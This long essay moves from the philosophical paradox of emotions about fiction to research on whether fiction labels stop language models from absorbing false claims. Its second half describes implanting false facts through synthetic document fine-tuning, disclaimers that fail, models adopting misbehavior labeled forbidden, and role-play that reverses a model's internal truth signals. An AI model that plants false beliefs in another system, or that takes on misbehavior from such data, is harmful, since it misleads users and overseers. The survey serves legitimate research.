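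One objection is that Charles's fear feels real to him, and he doesn't seem to be playing anything. Walton answered that people often imagine things without deciding to, and then feel more as if they are watching what they imagine than creating it. He also thought that the strength of a feeling does not show what kind of feeling it is.

The test of action is a bigger problem for Walton. Derek Matravers pointed out that people also pity victims in history books, whom they can't help either. Walton's defenders can say that a reader of history would help if she could get there, whereas trying to help Mercutio makes no sense. But this difference could come from people's beliefs about the victims rather than their feelings for them. Some emotions about real people, such as admiration, need not lead to action at all. And pity for Sethe, who escapes from slavery in Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, might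 lead a reader to support reparations. Friend concludes that emotions vary by degrees in intensity, bodily effects and influence on action, with no sharp line between the fictional and the ordinary kind. That seems right, and it leaves little reason to deny that Charles is afraid.

### Vivid thoughts and brief illusions

Many philosophers reject the third claim instead. Peter Lamarque and Noël Carroll argue that merely thinking of something can produce an emotion, a view called the thought theory. A cook who pictures her knife slipping may wince, even though she knows it hasn't. Similarly, the thought of a demon can terrify a viewer who doesn't believe in demons. The thought may have to be vivid, since people with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, hardly sweated in response to frightening stories.

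Walton objected that Charles doesn't consider the thought of the slime dangerous or try to get away from it. A thought theorist can reply that Charles is afraid of the slime, not of the thought that causes his fear.

It is harder to explain why the listener's pity ends when the man admits to having no sister, because the listener can still think about her suffering. Florian Cova and Fabrice Teroni argue that this puzzle survives even if the third claim is false. Emotions usually depend on whether their object exists, so the exception for novels still needs explaining. One answer is that the confession makes the listener think about the liar instead of the sister. An experimenter could test this by asking listeners to keep imagining the sister after the confession. If a vivid thought is enough to cause pity, some of it should return.

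In 2016, Cova and Teroni also asked ordinary people about the third claim. Participants tended to find it intuitive but rejected it as false. This helps explain why the paradox seems compelling at first and why so many people come to think it can't be right. These responses are not evidence about how emotions work, since people could be wrong about their own feelings.

Older theories reject the second claim and hold that audiences briefly believe in what they see. This is one way to read Coleridge's remark about the suspension of disbelief. Radford objected that this view "turns adults into children". Small children at a pantomime shout warnings and may try to climb onto the stage, but adults do not try to stop Mercutio's killer. Katherine Thomson-Jones added that a viewer who stopped believing that a film's zombies were fictional would be too frightened to appreciate the special effects.

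Jake Quilty-Dunn defended a narrower version in 2015. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that only the viewer's visual system is under an illusion. It processes a filmed face much like a real one and produces a perceptual belief that the person exists, which contradicts what the viewer knows. Carroll objects that films don't look much like real scenes, since viewers can see the edges of the screen and can't look around a character by moving their heads. Quilty-Dunn could reply that the visual system may still treat the face as real, even if it doesn't treat the whole scene that way. But his theory can't explain why people cry when reading fiction.

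Readers can cry over Anna Karenina for pages without ever forgetting that she is fictional. Gilbert's view that people accept whatever they understand implies that readers briefly believe what they read in novels, but if that belief caused their tears, they should stop crying once they remember that she isn't real.

### Feelings that help people plan

Gendler and Kovakovich (2006), in *Genuine Rational Fictional Emotions*, call the three claims the Response Condition, the Belief Condition and the Coordination Condition. They reject the last and argue that emotions about fiction are real and rational. They draw on work by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, which suggests that people make good decisions about imagined futures only if imagining those futures makes them feel something.

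Suppose a woman who has been drinking thinks about driving home. She imagines hitting a child, feels horrified and calls a taxi. She doesn't believe the accident has happened, and her horror makes it less likely to happen. If she could feel horror only at outcomes she already expected, the horror would come too late to help her choose.

Radford could accept all this, because he allowed feelings about things that might really happen. Nobody can prevent Anna Karenina's death by feeling sad about it. Usefulness is also the wrong kind of defense because, as Friend notes, Radford was asking whether these emotions fit the facts, not whether they have practical benefits.

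The woman's horror is also appropriate, not just useful, because hitting a child would be horrible whether or not she ever does it. Pity for Anna can be appropriate in the same way, because what happens to her in the novel is pitiable. Feeling that an event would be terrible is consistent with knowing that it never occurred. This seems the best answer to Radford, although it does not excuse every feeling about fiction, since some affect how people deal with the real world.

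### The same material labeled real or fictional

If emotions required belief, people should feel little or nothing about a sad film once they knew it was fictional. Humbert-Droz, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Lost in Intensity*, found flaws in most experiments testing this. In one, Thalia Goldstein told viewers either that a film's plot came from the director's or screenwriter's own experience or that it was made up. Their emotions did not differ, but both groups were watching an obviously fictional film. Another experiment compared a documentary about the Rwandan genocide with a historical reconstruction, so the material differed as well as the label. In a third, researchers showed people pictures of mutilated bodies and told some of them that the injuries were film makeup. Those participants may have seen the pictures as real photographs of unhurt actors.

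Marco Sperduti and his co-workers avoided these problems in a 2016 study. They showed people silent clips lasting four or five seconds, and labeled the same clips as real footage for some people and as excerpts from fake documentaries for others. People reported weaker feelings about unpleasant clips when the clips were labeled as fictional. The label made no difference to their reported feelings about pleasant or neutral clips, and it had no significant effect on electrodermal activity, a measure of arousal based on sweating.

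*Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing* (2023) points out that clips of a few seconds may be too short for viewers to become immersed. Humbert-Droz and colleagues report two studies with longer material (five-minute videos and one-page texts). In the first, 46 women judged for themselves how fictional each item was. The more fictional they thought a sad item was, the less sadness they reported (r = −.337). The correlation accounts for only about 11% of the variation in sadness, and it might have arisen because items that made people sad also seemed more real to them.

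In the second study, the researchers therefore assigned the labels themselves. Participants again reported less sadness under the "fictional" label. Their heart rate and frowning-muscle activity did not differ significantly between labels. Among those who watched videos, skin conductance responses were more frequent under the fictional label. The researchers took this as a sign of weaker sadness because they associate intense sadness with infrequent responses. This is weak evidence, since only one of three bodily measures showed an effect, and the researchers acknowledge that it could be a false positive. Self-reported sadness is more consistent across the studies, though participants who knew the label may have reported what they thought they ought to feel.

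*The Paradox of Fiction Revisited* (2021) compared social rejection in improvised scenes with rejection in real life, and found fairly similar bodily responses. It quotes a student teacher who felt "slightly annoyed and taken aback" during one exercise, despite knowing that the others had been told to be rude. But such an exercise differs somewhat from a novel, because real people were turning away from the student.

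Brain imaging hasn't settled the question either. Altmann found that brain activity differed between stories labeled fact and stories labeled fiction, but the differences seemed to reflect what readers were thinking about more than how strongly they felt.

A fiction label probably makes people somewhat less sad on average, but it doesn't come close to removing the sadness. This is strong evidence against the third claim. Some individuals may be exceptions to the average. Oscar Wilde, for example, said that the death of Lucien de Rubempré, a character in Balzac, was one of the greatest tragedies of his life.

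These results can't show whether Walton was right, because he never said that make-believe fear had to be weaker than real fear. Sperduti's team concluded from the data that emotions about fiction are genuine, but team member Jérôme Pelletier argued elsewhere that the same data supported a view closer to Walton's. A better test would measure impulses to act, for example whether viewers lean away from a threat less when they know it is fictional.

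### When a feeling leaves the story

If emotions respond to what people imagine as well as to what they believe, crying at a film is a normal result of imagining something sad, not a failure. Defining leakage as any effect of fiction on feeling would include this crying, so it makes more sense to count a feeling as leakage only when it changes what someone later believes or does.

Friend similarly calls an emotion compartmentalized to the extent that it stays within the story, and thinks ordinary standards apply to whatever part of it a person carries into the real world. A reader can reasonably be terrified of the vampire Lestat while reading Anne Rice, but it would be unreasonable to hang garlic around the house afterward. Because *Beloved* is realistic about the horrors of slavery, readers can reasonably extend their pity for Sethe to people who were really enslaved. Friend adds that facts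 can matter even to feelings about the story itself. The film *The Patriot*, for example, invites anger at atrocities that the British never committed in the American War of Independence.

Suppose someone stops swimming in the sea after seeing a film about a shark. Sharks, unlike Lestat, exist, so a little caution might be sensible. But she learned nothing from the film about the beach where she swims. If she stays out of the water because the film left her with a vivid image of an attack, her fear is mistaken, because it is out of proportion to the danger. Her terror in the cinema was not a mistake, even if it caused this later fear.

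Limited evidence suggests that fiction has lasting emotional effects. Bal and Veltkamp (2013), in *How Does Fiction Reading Influence Empathy?*, had 66 Dutch students read either a Sherlock Holmes story or nonfiction. Over the following week, empathy rose among readers of the story who had been emotionally transported by it and fell among those who had not. A second experiment, with a chapter from José Saramago's *Blindness*, found only the fall among readers who had not been transported. The researchers did not control how absorbed readers became, and the students rated their own empathy, so it isn't clear that the emotions caused the change.

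Fiction's effects on beliefs about danger can be specific. Liao and Gendler describe a study in which people exposed to armed robbery in a video game came to think robbery more likely in the real world, but did not change their views about assault, rape or murder. If the game had only made them anxious, they would probably have thought those crimes more likely too, so the result looks more like a belief about robbery than a mood.

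Liao and Gendler also cite research finding that films that portray smoking positively made young people more inclined to smoke, but that showing an anti-smoking message beforehand canceled the effect. General warnings that a story may contain errors have mostly failed to protect readers, so it may have helped that this message addressed a specific idea. The message gave viewers a reason not to copy the characters without giving them a reason to care less about them.

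## How much framed content language models absorb

Researchers can control a language model's training text far more closely than a person's reading. They can train one copy of a model on thousands of documents marked as false, train an identical copy on the same documents without the mark, and compare their answers. How well the mark keeps a model from absorbing the false content depends on how the text reaches the model.

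### Prompts and training

Some text reaches a model through its prompt, which is everything the model is given when it answers, including the user's question, the conversation so far and often a "system prompt" of standing instructions. The prompt doesn't change the model itself, so a short story pasted into one conversation normally has no effect on later ones.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. During training, a program has the model predict each next piece of a text, then adjusts the weights to make the correct piece more likely. After training, only these adjustments remain, not the text. Developers first train a model on a vast collection of web pages, books and other text. Further training on a smaller, chosen set of texts is called fine-tuning.

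During training, a language model can get better at predicting a false sentence without learning that the document labeled it false. The label can affect later answers only if training has associated the label with the claim, whereas a label in the prompt is still present when the model answers.

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) use "believe" to mean only that a model behaves as if a claim were true. This convention is useful because researchers don't have to settle whether models have beliefs like a person's.

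Models can learn facts from realistic documents about events that never happened. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) mixed such documents into ordinary web text at a rate of about one in 20. Models trained on this mixture got better at answering questions about the events. Bare lists of the invented facts helped least, although they stated the facts most directly. The documents were not labelled as fiction, so the experiment doesn't show what effect a label would have.

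### Implanting a false fact

*Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how deeply such learning goes. The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, in which one model writes thousands of documents that take a false claim for granted, and researchers then fine-tune another model on them. For each claim, they trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters, on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages. They added an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model would not bring up the claim constantly.

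The 24 false claims ranged from plausible to absurd. Some concerned recent events. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The most blatant contradicted basic knowledge. One was that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square.

After training on documents that said cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the model repeated the number and also used it when asked to write code for a smart oven. The trained models kept most of their false claims through four rounds of argument with another model, and also when told that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. Blatantly false claims were the least stable. For example, the model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to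 find the errors in a text.

The researchers also examined the models' internal activity with probes, which are simple statistical classifiers. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths, still identified most of the falsehoods, but not the most plausible ones. This probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have kept some trace that the claims were unreal. But the synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference.

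### Disclaimers and pretending

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in the blatant claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. Calling each text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" worked no better.

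The model could understand the notices. When the researchers asked it whether such a document was trustworthy, it easily recognized that the document was false. Either it didn't use this ability during training, or using it made no difference. The model also learned the claims about equally well whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

Telling the model to pretend had a much larger effect. The researchers trained it on conversations between a user and an assistant, with a system prompt that set out the false facts, said they were false and told the model to act as if they were true. When they removed this prompt and asked ordinary questions, the model showed no sign of believing any of the claims. The same instruction worked less well at the top of documents. It prevented belief in the blatant claims and, on one test, weakened belief in the others without eliminating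 it.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the false claims as part of a role, so they did not affect its answers outside that role. A simpler possibility is that, because the system prompt already contained the false facts, the model could predict the conversations from the prompt, and training therefore did less to store those facts in the weights.

Sutradhar and Roger trained a model on documents about false facts. Before each document, a system prompt stated the relevant fact but did not tell the model to pretend. When they adjusted the weights in small steps, the model came to treat the facts as true only when the prompt stated them. With larger steps, it also believed them without the prompt. Stating a false fact in the prompt during training can therefore help prevent the model from believing it when the prompt is absent.

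That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Slocum's longer notices also summarized the false facts and still didn't keep models from absorbing the plausible ones. A better test would train one model on conversations with a system prompt that presented the facts as true, and another on conversations with instructions to pretend in the system prompt. If only the second model answered correctly without the prompt, the instruction to pretend would explain the difference.

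### Editing the training signal

Harry Mayne and his co-authors later named the failure of such disclaimers "Negation Neglect". One false claim they tested was that the singer Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. According to *Epistemic Goggles* (Penman, 2026), models came to believe this from documents with strongly worded warnings at both the beginning and the end. Penman adds that models trained on examples of misbehavior labeled as forbidden adopted the misbehavior nearly as often as models trained on the same examples without labels.

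Penman ran new tests on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and built a module called Goggles to fix the problem. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights according to a gradient, and Goggles alters that gradient before each adjustment. Penman trained Goggles so that a model fine-tuned on unlabeled documents would give answers similar to those of a copy that had been told the documents were fictional. Goggles could then process documents on new subjects, and the finished model ran without it.

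The table gives the share of answers that treated the claims as fictional. Besides the Sheeran story, the documents described an invented dentist in Portland, 24 invented novelists, and a mixed set of 50 invented people and things. The last row gives results for a version of Goggles that taught the model to attribute the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Mixed |
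|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled documents | 22% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Documents labeled fictional | 22% | 0% | 1% | 12% |
| Unlabeled documents, with Goggles | 94% | 76% | 89% | 94% |
| Unlabeled documents, with the Redwood version | 99% | 90% | 93% | 98% |

Models trained on labeled documents treated the claims as fictional about 9% of the time on average, compared with 15% for models trained on unlabeled documents. The labels therefore gave no overall protection (a label discount of about zero). They probably did no harm either, since most of the difference comes from the dentist case, where the result for unlabeled documents varied widely between runs.

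Penman reports that Goggles raised the figure from about 9% to about 91%. The four results for the standard version average 88%, and those for the Redwood version average 95%. The module also seems selective, because it hardly changed the models' answers about real facts related to the invented subjects.

These results show that a model can learn both what a document says and that it is fictional, although ordinary training on labeled text doesn't reliably produce this outcome. Goggles still requires someone to decide which documents to send through it, and each combination of model and label needs its own module, which takes about 190 hours of processor time to train. Goggles also stopped working when later fine-tuning used smaller adjustments than the module had been trained with.

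### False answers and false decisions

A model that gives a false answer may not act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They trained control models on the same sentences with the correct capitals. The models trained on false statements rated the false capital as more likely than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

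The researchers then had the models play a guessing game with eight city cards. Each model answered seven questions about whether a country's capital was in a given set of four cities, and a fixed rule chose the card that best matched its answers. The misled models' answers led to the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the control models' did. Direct questions would have made the false training look much more influential than it was in this game.

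This seems to conflict with Slocum's finding that implanted claims affect related tasks. The results probably differ because Tian and Rizoiu used short, repetitive statements, while Slocum used thousands of varied documents. When Slocum's team instead trained a model on paraphrases of a single description, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tests of broader reasoning.

A model trained on realistic misinformation can also retain the general false story after losing the details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over deliberately lit fires. After training on the posts, 15 of 36 answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 1 of 36 after training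 on neutral text. That is a leakage rate of about 39 percentage points, though the count varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs.

Most of the prompts did not mention arson. Models sometimes lost the number 183 but still said that police had arrested people for arson, so a test for the number alone would have missed part of the effect. In the capitals experiment, Tian and Rizoiu also found that further training on the truth restored the correct facts but not the decisions that depended on them.

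### A weaker sense of what is invented

False documents can also affect what a model accepts about unrelated things. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 48 things was real or fictional. Half were real, such as the mineral olivine, and half were invented by the researchers, such as "orrenite". They scored each model by taking the average probability it gave to "real" for the real things and subtracting the average for the invented ones, so 1 means perfect discrimination and 0 means none.

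| Model | Real things judged real | Invented things judged real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| After synthetic document fine-tuning | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |

The second row averages 25 models, each trained on documents about a single false fact. The gap narrowed because these models accepted many more invented things, even though their training was not about those things. They were no more doubtful about real things. Synthetic documents often mention made-up researchers and institutions as if they were well known, and a model may learn from this that unfamiliar names usually belong to something real.

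Famous fiction was less affected. For a set that included Hogwarts and Middle-earth, the average probability of "real" rose only from 0.002 to 0.063. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

The experiment shows that testing a model only on the implanted fact can miss some of what it has absorbed. The documents had no warning labels, so the experiment didn't test whether labels would have prevented the damage.

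### False facts and role-play in the prompt

Models handle false claims better when the claims are in the prompt. The original Qwen3-8B would often go along with a false fact in its system prompt, but it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt. After a user objected twice, it still asserted the false fact in only 0.6% of conversations. Slocum's team similarly found that a persuasive prompt could get Llama to use a false claim in its work, but that the model often gave up the claim when challenged.

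Fine-tuning can weaken this tendency to name the source. Sutradhar and Roger trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt. The model then often treated new false facts in its prompt as its own knowledge. It still asserted them after two objections in 47% of conversations.

Role-play can also temporarily change what a model treats as true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked it yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in its internal activity that separated true answers from false ones. They included examples where the model had been told to give the opposite answer to every question, so that the pattern would reflect whether an answer was true and not just whether the model was supposed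 to give it.

The researchers then replayed a scripted conversation in which the assistant praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally called itself a god. On questions about these topics, the internal pattern reversed, so false answers now looked true. The model's accuracy on them fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

Explicit stories had much less effect than the role-played conversations. The pattern hardly changed after a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, and it changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model with the same name as the tested model.

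Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversal as role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious. The pattern flipped back and forth as the model took each side in turn, which a lasting change of belief would not have produced.

This fits Slocum's finding about pretending. A role can strongly affect a model's answers during a conversation, but training on that role can leave its ordinary answers unchanged. In both cases, the false claims seem tied to the role.

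The comparison between conversations and stories doesn't isolate the effect of a fiction label, because the assistant made the false claims in its own voice in the conversations but only narrated events in the stories. The researchers also tested only two stories. They could separate the effect of the label from that of the assistant's role by replaying the chakra conversation after telling the model that it was a scene from a play.

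### Repetition and the source of words

Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested whether four language models show the illusory truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts, with one statement appearing in every feed. It then rated the truth of that statement and three new ones on a seven-point scale. In separate runs, the models rated importance instead, to test whether repetition raised every kind of rating.

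| Model | Change in rated truth | Change in rated importance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Only Gemma showed a large effect that was strongest for ratings of truth. Repetition raised Qwen's ratings of importance even more than its ratings of truth, so Qwen may simply have rated familiar statements higher. GPT-5-nano, a small model from OpenAI, did not rate repeated statements as any truer. An experimenter who tested only one of these models could have concluded either that language models are very susceptible to repetition or that they are immune to it.

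In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models can tell their own words from a user's. For each pair of words, six open models either read both or read the first and supplied the second. When asked immediately, they always recognized the words they had supplied. When asked after a block of 10 or 20 pairs, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's.

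The average of these two figures is 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. The earlier turns were still in the conversation, so the models had the information they needed but often failed to use it. Some also had a strong bias toward one answer. In tests without feedback, one version of Gemma 3 27B attributed all its own words to the user in 376 of 400 runs. Telling the models whether each answer was right improved their average accuracy on their own words but lowered it on the user's.

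Ranjan and colleagues did not ask whether any of the words were fictional. But if a model can't identify who supplied a word, it may also have trouble tracing a claim back to a story it wrote earlier in a long conversation.

### Results from larger models

Most of these experiments used small models or models with public weights, typically with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Their figures are a poor guide to the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable. The most capable model that Slocum and colleagues trained, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (released in 2025), absorbed the false claims especially well. However, they had to train it on conversations because OpenAI did not offer training on plain documents.

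More capable models don't seem more resistant to false training documents. In several families of open models, Slocum and colleagues found that larger versions believed the claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. Giving a 32-billion-parameter model more time to reason before answering made almost no difference. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that role-play had the strongest effect on their largest model and little effect on a version with 4 billion parameters.

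However, larger models may be better at keeping track of a claim's source. After similar training on thousands of false facts, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model used facts from its prompt without naming the source no more than 20% of the time, compared with about 76% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The two models were from different generations of Qwen, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

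Capable models can also change their stated views in response to a prompt. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jiayi Geng and others in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion. That study used arguments rather than fiction, so it doesn't show how well GPT-5 would handle a labeled story. Outside researchers can test how prompts affect any model they can talk to, but they need permission to fine-tune a model to repeat the training experiments, and access to its internal activity to repeat Lampinen's.

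## Comparing human and model leakage

People also repeat claims they have been told are false, so it isn't necessarily strange when a model does. To find out whether a model does this unusually often, researchers need to compare it with people in a similar situation. No human situation matches a model's exactly, but some are close enough to be useful.

### Matching the situations

A student who takes a quiz minutes after reading a story is most like a model answering questions about a story in its prompt, but the student has put the story away, while the model still has access to every word. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one task, the people and models read a short story and then answered questions about the order of events. The models did almost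 perfectly on all ten tasks. For example, people could repeat an average of 6.88 digits in order, while every model could repeat 20. Asking the models to imitate people with limited memories usually made little difference.

Wang and colleagues brought a model's scores closer to human scores by having it summarize what it read in no more than four notes, then answer from the notes alone. Researchers could study leakage this way, but the results would depend on the notes. If the model wrote down that the Atlantic was the largest ocean but left out that a character in a story had said so, it would have no record of the source when it answered the question.

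Even with the full text in the prompt, models make some humanlike mistakes. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models had nearly perfect recall but made errors similar to people's when they had to recognize what they had seen. The models that Ranjan and colleagues tested often credited their own words to the user, and people tend to make the same kind of mistake in a similar task.

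A person tested weeks after reading a story is more like a trained model, since both have to answer without the text. But the person may remember reading the story and can use that memory to judge a claim from it. A trained model may repeat a claim without being able to connect it to any particular document.

A model playing a role is like an actor, or a child in a pretend game. When Slocum and colleagues told Llama to pretend that false facts were true, it went along with them, but much less so if they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. Even after they trained it on such conversations, it showed no sign of believing the false facts once they removed the instruction to pretend. Actors keep more of a role after months of rehearsal. But the student actor who caught himself using his character's walk had picked up a habit, whereas the experiments on models measured factual claims.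 A closer comparison would test whether actors come to believe false things that their characters say.

### Why raw leakage rates are not comparable

In the standard story experiment, a student reads a false sentence once. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to adopt a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). At 250 words a minute, a person would need roughly 50 to 250 hours to read that much.

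The scoring also differs. Students can leave a question blank, and researchers count story errors as a share of all questions. Slocum's team had another model judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and dropped ambiguous answers. If the first experiment on careless narrators had similarly counted only correct answers and story errors, the same answers would have given a story error rate of 63% instead of 36.5% after misleading sentences, and a leakage rate of 50 percentage points instead of 32.

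Other judges follow different rules. Sutradhar and Roger put 80 false facts, one at a time, in the prompt of the original Qwen3-8B. The model's answers followed the false fact 30% of the time. Only 8% of answers did so without naming the prompt as the source, and Sutradhar and Roger counted only those as belief. Marsh's readers often knew that they were using the stories, so the same rule might have excluded many of their errors. Penman used a broader definition, which counted a model as having absorbed the claim if it invented opening hours for the fictional dentist's practice, even if it never repeated the claim.

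People and models also start with different knowledge. Students in the first narrator experiment correctly answered only about 31% of questions after neutral sentences, while a large model would probably answer most of them correctly. A false sentence that teaches a student something new might therefore have to override what a model had already learned. Slocum's team found that the probability a model assigned to a false answer before training was a good predictor of how well training implanted it, and a better one than the model's own rating of the claim's plausibility.

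Finally, it isn't obvious what counts as one participant. Ranjan and colleagues treated each of 200 runs of a model as a separate participant, but these runs are more like one person taking a test 200 times than like 200 people.

### What the label discount corrects

The label discount avoids some of these problems because it compares people with other people and models with other models. Anything that multiplies the leakage rate equally with and without the label cancels out, so a stricter test that halved both rates would leave the discount unchanged.

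The experiment with the expert and inexpert Wandas shows this with real data. The table gives leakage rates under two scoring rules, with story errors after accurate sentences as the baseline.

| Questions counted | Leakage with the expert | Leakage with the inexpert narrator | Label discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 51 points | 37 points | 0.27 |
| Only those answered correctly or with a story error | 76 points | 57 points | 0.25 |

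Changing the rule raised the expert's leakage rate by about half but hardly affected the discount.

The discount shrinks as leakage approaches its maximum, so it doesn't correct for everything. Suppose each unlabeled document has a 0.1% chance of implanting a claim, and a label halves that chance.

| Documents | Leakage without the label | Leakage with the label | Label discount |
|---|---|---|---|
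| 1 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 39.4% | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 99.3% | 0.01 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a label could seem useless after thousands of documents even if it halved the effect of each one. Some of Penman's results may have this problem. Models trained on unlabeled texts about invented novelists treated the novelists as fictional in only 1% of answers, so labels could hardly have lowered that figure, and a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed.

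The Ed Sheeran result is better evidence that the labels failed. After training on about 10,000 documents, models treated the claim as fictional in 22% of answers, with or without labels. If the labels had worked as well as the careless narrators in the first experiment, models trained with them would have treated the claim as fictional in about 40% of answers (counting all remaining answers as leakage). Penman also tested the models repeatedly during training and found that the labels did little to slow the models' shift toward believing the claim.

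### Comparing similar cues

The label discount for careless narrators was about 0.23, compared with roughly zero for labels in Penman's training experiments. This makes people look somewhat better than models at using warning signs, but the comparison is rough because the cues differ. A careless narrator is sometimes right, so a sensible reader would still believe some of what she said. A notice that a document's claims are false gives much stronger grounds for rejecting them. But the narrators' failings came up throughout the stories, while a notice usually appears only at the beginning or end of a document.

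The table compares more similar cues where possible.

| Cue | Label discount in people | Label discount in trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Less credible source | About 0.23 | No clear benefit |
| Fiction label | Little or none | About 0 overall |
| Notice identifying what is false | About 0.08 for one retraction alone, 0.77 with another explanation | Some for blatant claims, little or none for plausible ones |
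| Instruction to pretend | No comparable figure | Near 1 in conversations, lower in documents |

The figures for people in the third row come from Johnson and Seifert's warehouse reports, where the notice arrived after the claim.

The first row isn't a close match either, because Slocum's team varied the institutions that documents cited but never described a source as careless. Replacing technical language with everyday wording weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Slocum's team and Penman both cite work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and others suggesting that models can learn during training to give more weight to reliable-looking sources. The lack of an effect in Slocum's experiment may therefore not hold for all training.

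### Whether model leakage is unusual

Fiction labels do little to stop people from absorbing false facts, and people rely on retracted claims even when they remember the retraction. Both findings support the view that model leakage is ordinary. This argument works for incidental facts, such as the size of an ocean, but less well for a document's central claims. Readers of a novel rarely come to believe that its main character exists, but Penman's models usually treated invented novelists as real even after training on labeled texts. A person who had read six short texts about such a novelist, all labeled fictional, would probably be much less likely to think the novelist was real, though this has not been tested.

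The main reason to call model leakage unusual is that models follow a label almost perfectly when the document is in the prompt, according to Penman, but hardly use the label when they were trained on the document. People show a milder version of this contrast, since Marsh's readers could say that an answer came from a story but gave it anyway. A gap as large as the one in models has no clear human parallel.

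The gap seems to come from ordinary fine-tuning, since Goggles largely closed it. In-context distillation, another method Penman tried, also largely closed it. In this method, a model trains on the documents while learning to match the answers of a copy told that they are fictional. Models trained this way treated the Sheeran claim as fictional in 95% of answers and the invented dentist as fictional in all of them.

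A third view is that the comparison makes no sense because training is unlike reading. A reader can stop to ask whether a remark in a story is true, whereas fine-tuning adjusts a model to predict the text. Penman suggests that labels may have little influence because they make up so little of the text. Sutradhar and Roger found that the size of each adjustment, which has no human equivalent, can determine the result.

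This objection is a good reason not to infer a shared cause from similar results, since labels could fail equally in people and models for different reasons. But researchers can compare outcomes without assuming a shared cause, as long as they use the same test and don't treat reading a sentence once as equivalent to a training step.

### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could resolve much of the disagreement by giving people and models the same stories, labels and questions. Each story should have accurate, neutral and misleading versions of incidental facts, along with central claims such as the existence of an invented novelist. It should also contain clues that could lead readers to a false conclusion, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

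Some copies would have no label, while others would have a fiction label, a notice identifying the false claims, or a careless narrator. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) offers a partial template for these materials. Its texts include fantastical stories, encyclopedia articles with false facts, and claims from a friend's "very strange" book.

People would read one or more versions of each story over several weeks, while models would train on between one and thousands of versions. The researchers could then compare people and models at the exposures that produced the same leakage rate, say 30 percentage points, when the stories had no label. They wouldn't have to decide how many training documents equal one reading, and leakage would be high enough for a label to reduce it. They should also vary the size of the training adjustments and train several copies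 of each model on the documents in different orders.

People and models would answer the questions beforehand, so that the researchers could separate the facts each already knew from those they didn't. For models, the researchers should also record the probability of the false answer. They would test people minutes after reading, with the story either put away or open in front of them, and again two weeks later. They would test models with the story in the prompt and after training on it.

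People and models could both leave answers blank, and the researchers would score them by the same rule. The test should include decisions and conclusions as well as direct questions, because Tian and Rizoiu found that a correct factual answer doesn't guarantee a correct decision. In their bushfire experiment, they varied the number in the posts separately from the wording. Misleading wording about arrests led models to say that police had arrested people for arson even when the posts gave the accurate number, 24.

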